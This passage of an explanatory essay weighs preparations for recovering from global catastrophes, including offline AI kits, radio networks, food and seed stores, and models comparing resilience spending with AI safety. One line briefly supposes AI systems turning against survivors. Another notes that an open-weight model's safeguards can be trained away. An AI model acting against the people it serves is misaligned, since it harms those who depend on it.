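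Adding such a requirement soon would be cheaper than waiting. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), argues that mistakes will become difficult and very expensive to correct once AI is built into critical infrastructure. It compares AI with the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled to secure them ever since. In *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, the OT Cyber Coalition, a group of industrial cybersecurity firms, calls for operational resilience to become a central aim of US AI policy. Some of its 18 recommendations would promote AI-based defences, which could protect control systems but also add another kind of dependence.

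### Storing knowledge, models and spare parts

Several organisations already store knowledge for the distant future. In 2020 GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, put 21 terabytes of code on film in a disused coal mine in Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. Survivors could read the archive's introductory guide with a magnifying glass, but they would need a scanner and a computer to read most of the code.

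No similar public programme seems to store AI models together with machines to run them. Such a programme needn't cost much. If a kit with a laptop, a solar panel, an open-weight model, an offline encyclopedia and a printed guide cost $1,500, then 4,000 kits would cost $6 million. The laptop's password should be printed on its case so that whoever finds it can log in. Somebody would have to charge and test the kits every year, because batteries age and flash drives can lose data after several years without power.

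Denkenberger and colleagues propose a radio network that would fit well with these kits. Ten large shortwave stations would broadcast instructions to 4,000 small receivers, each of which could connect to a laptop and a printer. They estimate the network would cost about $5 million and put 80% of the world's population within a day's walk of a receiver. The first message would be that a plan exists and people shouldn't panic. Later ones would cover how to make water safe, keep warm or convert a car so that an ox can pull it.

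Spare parts are much more expensive. In 2013, a sniper attack on a California substation disabled 17 transformers, and the repairs and improvements took about a month and cost roughly $100 million. Utilities could shorten the long wait for new transformers by agreeing on a few standard designs and sharing a stock of spares.

### Food, seeds and refuges

Food reserves would give survivors time to set up other sources of food. Finland stores enough grain for at least six months of normal consumption, which would help a lot after one failed harvest but would run out during a nuclear winter that lasted years. A plan to produce resilient foods, which can be made even when crops fail, could supply the remaining need. For example, some factories already use bacteria to turn natural gas into fish feed, and engineers could work out in advance how to convert these factories to make food for people.

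The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which cost about $9 million to build, holds duplicates of seeds from collections around the world. When the Syrian war cut researchers off from their seed bank near Aleppo, they took duplicates from the vault, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later returned fresh seeds.

But the vault is meant for plant breeders and couldn't supply farmers directly. A typical sample is about 500 seeds. If each wheat seed produced 30 more and nobody ate any, three harvests would give:

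*500 × 30³ = 13.5 million seeds*

This is enough to sow three or four hectares. After six harvests there would be enough seed for almost 100,000 hectares, but people would need something else to eat in the meantime. Ordinary seed stores in farming regions would therefore help more in the first years, and the vault would help survivors replace varieties that had disappeared.

Refuges can work against a pandemic. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of the flu, which killed about a fifth of the people in neighbouring Western Samoa. A refuge for nuclear winter is harder to provide. Switzerland has shelter places for roughly its whole population, but people couldn't live in them for years.

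Rodriguez expects some people to survive most catastrophes even without a refuge, so a refuge might improve the chance of rebuilding more than the chance of survival. It would help most if it protected nurses, machinists and chemists, along with their tools. Leaving some easily dug coal in the ground would also help the survivors' descendants rebuild.

### Is preparing better value than AI safety?

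*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) models preparation for catastrophes that reduce food production. A 2021 model by Denkenberger and colleagues covers the loss of electricity and industry. Both models estimate how much a dollar of preparation would raise humanity's long-term potential, and compare this with a dollar for research on keeping advanced AI safe, assuming that AI safety has already received $3 billion.

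For a single type of catastrophe, the gain from preparing is roughly:

*yearly chance × years the preparation lasts × share of potential lost × share of that loss averted*

The models draw most of these inputs thousands of times from wide ranges. Each model has one version based partly on a survey or poll and another with inputs chosen by Anders Sandberg, one of the researchers. The table gives average inputs for the largest catastrophes and, in the last two rows, the models' results.

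| | Food, survey | Food, Sandberg | Electricity, poll | Electricity, Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Years the preparation lasts | 20 | 75 | 25 | 20 |
| Potential lost | 42% | 7% | 16% | 7% |
| Share of loss averted | 30% | 20% | 40% | 3% |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| Gain from the formula | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.004% |
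| Chance that the next dollar beats AI safety | 98% | 99% | Over 99% | 99% |
| Chance that the last dollar does | 84% | 93% | 88% | 50% |

The case for spending the first few million dollars on preparation looks strong in every version. The team had to set between three and seven inputs to pessimistic values at once before AI safety became better value than the next dollar of preparation. The case for spending the full budget is weaker. In Sandberg's version of the electricity model, there is a 76% chance that preparation, averaged over the full budget, is more cost-effective than AI safety. But the expected cost-effectiveness of AI safety is about five times as high, because there is a small chance that it is extremely effective.

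These percentages seem far too confident, because they cover only uncertainty within the models. The most important inputs are guesses about the very long-term future. For instance, the food survey suggests that a sudden 10% fall in food production would destroy 13% of humanity's potential, while Sandberg's figure is 0.03%, more than 400 times lower. Only eight of the 32 researchers surveyed replied. Four of the eight were affiliated with Denkenberger's organisation, ALLFED, and two of those four co-wrote the paper. The AI estimate also relies on a guess, that doubling all work on AI safety would prevent another 3% of bad outcomes, within a range of 0.1% to 10%.

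Three evaluators for The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of research, scored *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. The harshest evaluator objected that comparing resilient foods only with AI safety can make them look good just because the case for AI safety is poor, and wanted a comparison with doing nothing. This evaluator also called it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could avert some 40% of the impact of a nuclear war. The researchers agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low.

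Another dispute is about the value of early spending. The models assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent, so the first dollars do the most good by far. The evaluator thought a new food might be worth nothing until somebody had paid for the whole project. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that cheap early research makes success more likely. Their argument is plausible for a list of promising foods or a tested instruction sheet, but less so for a factory.

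The models also treat AI and the other catastrophes as independent, so they leave out societies' dependence on AI. If that dependence made societies worse at coping with a blackout, preparing for one would be worth more than the models suggest. The researchers didn't intend to take money away from AI safety. *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, a summary of the electricity model on the EA Forum, calls AI safety more important overall and says it should get more money in total.

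### Prevention or resilience?

Halving the chance of a nuclear war would reduce existential risk from nuclear war as much as halving the chance of not recovering from one. But only prevention would save the people the war would kill. 80,000 Hours also knows of fewer high-impact opportunities in resilience than in its top priorities.

Resilience could still be the better use of extra money because so few people work on it. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that the world spends billions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, whereas under $1 million had gone directly into preparing resilient foods by 2022. Resilience also helps with events that nobody can prevent, such as volcanic eruptions and solar storms. Protecting the US grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost about $20 billion, hundreds of times as much as the plan for living without electricity. But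 the plan wouldn't keep the power on, so it isn't really a substitute for protecting the grid.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions may both prevent catastrophes and support recovery, which makes the choice between the two less stark. An engineer who can run a grid by hand might stop a blackout from spreading in an ordinary year and help restart the grid after a war.

### Could preparing do harm?

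A backup plan might make leaders more willing to take risks. Denkenberger and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the 1980s, when studies of nuclear winter raised the expected deaths from a nuclear war from hundreds of millions to billions. Mikhail Gorbachev later gave these studies as one reason for reducing the Soviet arsenal. The team estimates that arsenals fell by about 20% before the Cold War ended, which would have reduced the damage from a war by perhaps 10%. The tenfold increase in expected harm therefore reduced the danger only slightly. By the same reasoning, a food plan would lose about 1% of its benefit by making war seem less terrible.

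This is one episode, and the Soviet Union was also running out of money. But the effect would have to be far larger to make a good plan harmful overall. If preparation averts 30% of the long-term loss from a catastrophe, the catastrophe would have to become 43% more likely to cancel the gain. If it averts only 3%, an increase of about 3% would be enough. Plans that sound reassuring but don't work are therefore the most dangerous kind. For example, a company might hand its control room over to AI because it had a written plan for manual operation that nobody had ever tried.

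Slowing the adoption of AI would protect skills, but it could also lead to avoidable deaths. The Kenyan clinicians made fewer errors with AI, though it isn't clear that their patients did better. Any harm from a delay would fall on patients now, while much of the benefit would go to the descendants of people who survived a catastrophe that may never happen. Weighing the two is partly an ethical question. Most employers don't have to choose, though. A hospital, for example, can adopt AI and still pay for staff to practice without it. Delay makes more sense for the control systems of power grids and water plants, whose operators should probably keep the old controls until they have shown that the service can run without the new ones.

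Survivors could also misuse stored AI. A warlord might use it to plan attacks or write propaganda, and someone might ask it how to make a pathogen. No company could monitor or withdraw an offline model, and people can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further. But storing a model that anyone can already download adds little danger, and survivors would have few working laboratories. Governments could reduce the risk further by choosing models whose developers had left detailed texts about pathogens out of the training data. They should also distribute many copies, so that no group controls the only one.

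### Measures that make sense either way

Some preparations would be useful whether AI helped survivors, failed them or made their situation worse.

| Preparation | If survivors have useful AI | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeships in vital trades | People can check AI's advice and carry it out | People can do the work and teach it |
| Printed instructions tested on beginners | AI can explain and adapt them | People can follow them alone |
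| Small power supplies with manual controls | They can run laptops and pumps | They can run pumps |
| Shortwave radio | One town's AI can advise many others | Experts can advise many towns |
| Food plans and local seed stores | AI can adjust the plan to the weather | Officials already have a plan to follow |

If AI systems or an oppressive government turned against survivors, manual controls would also be harder to take over remotely, and skills spread among many people would be harder to monopolise.

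Governments could test these preparations fairly cheaply. A town could spend a weekend running its water plant, clinic and food distribution without the internet or AI. It could then repeat the exercise with a few offline AI models on laptops and compare how many tasks people completed and how many dangerous mistakes they made each time. The exercise would reveal problems such as stuck valves and instructions nobody understands, though a weekend can't reproduce hunger, grief or ten years of lost practice.
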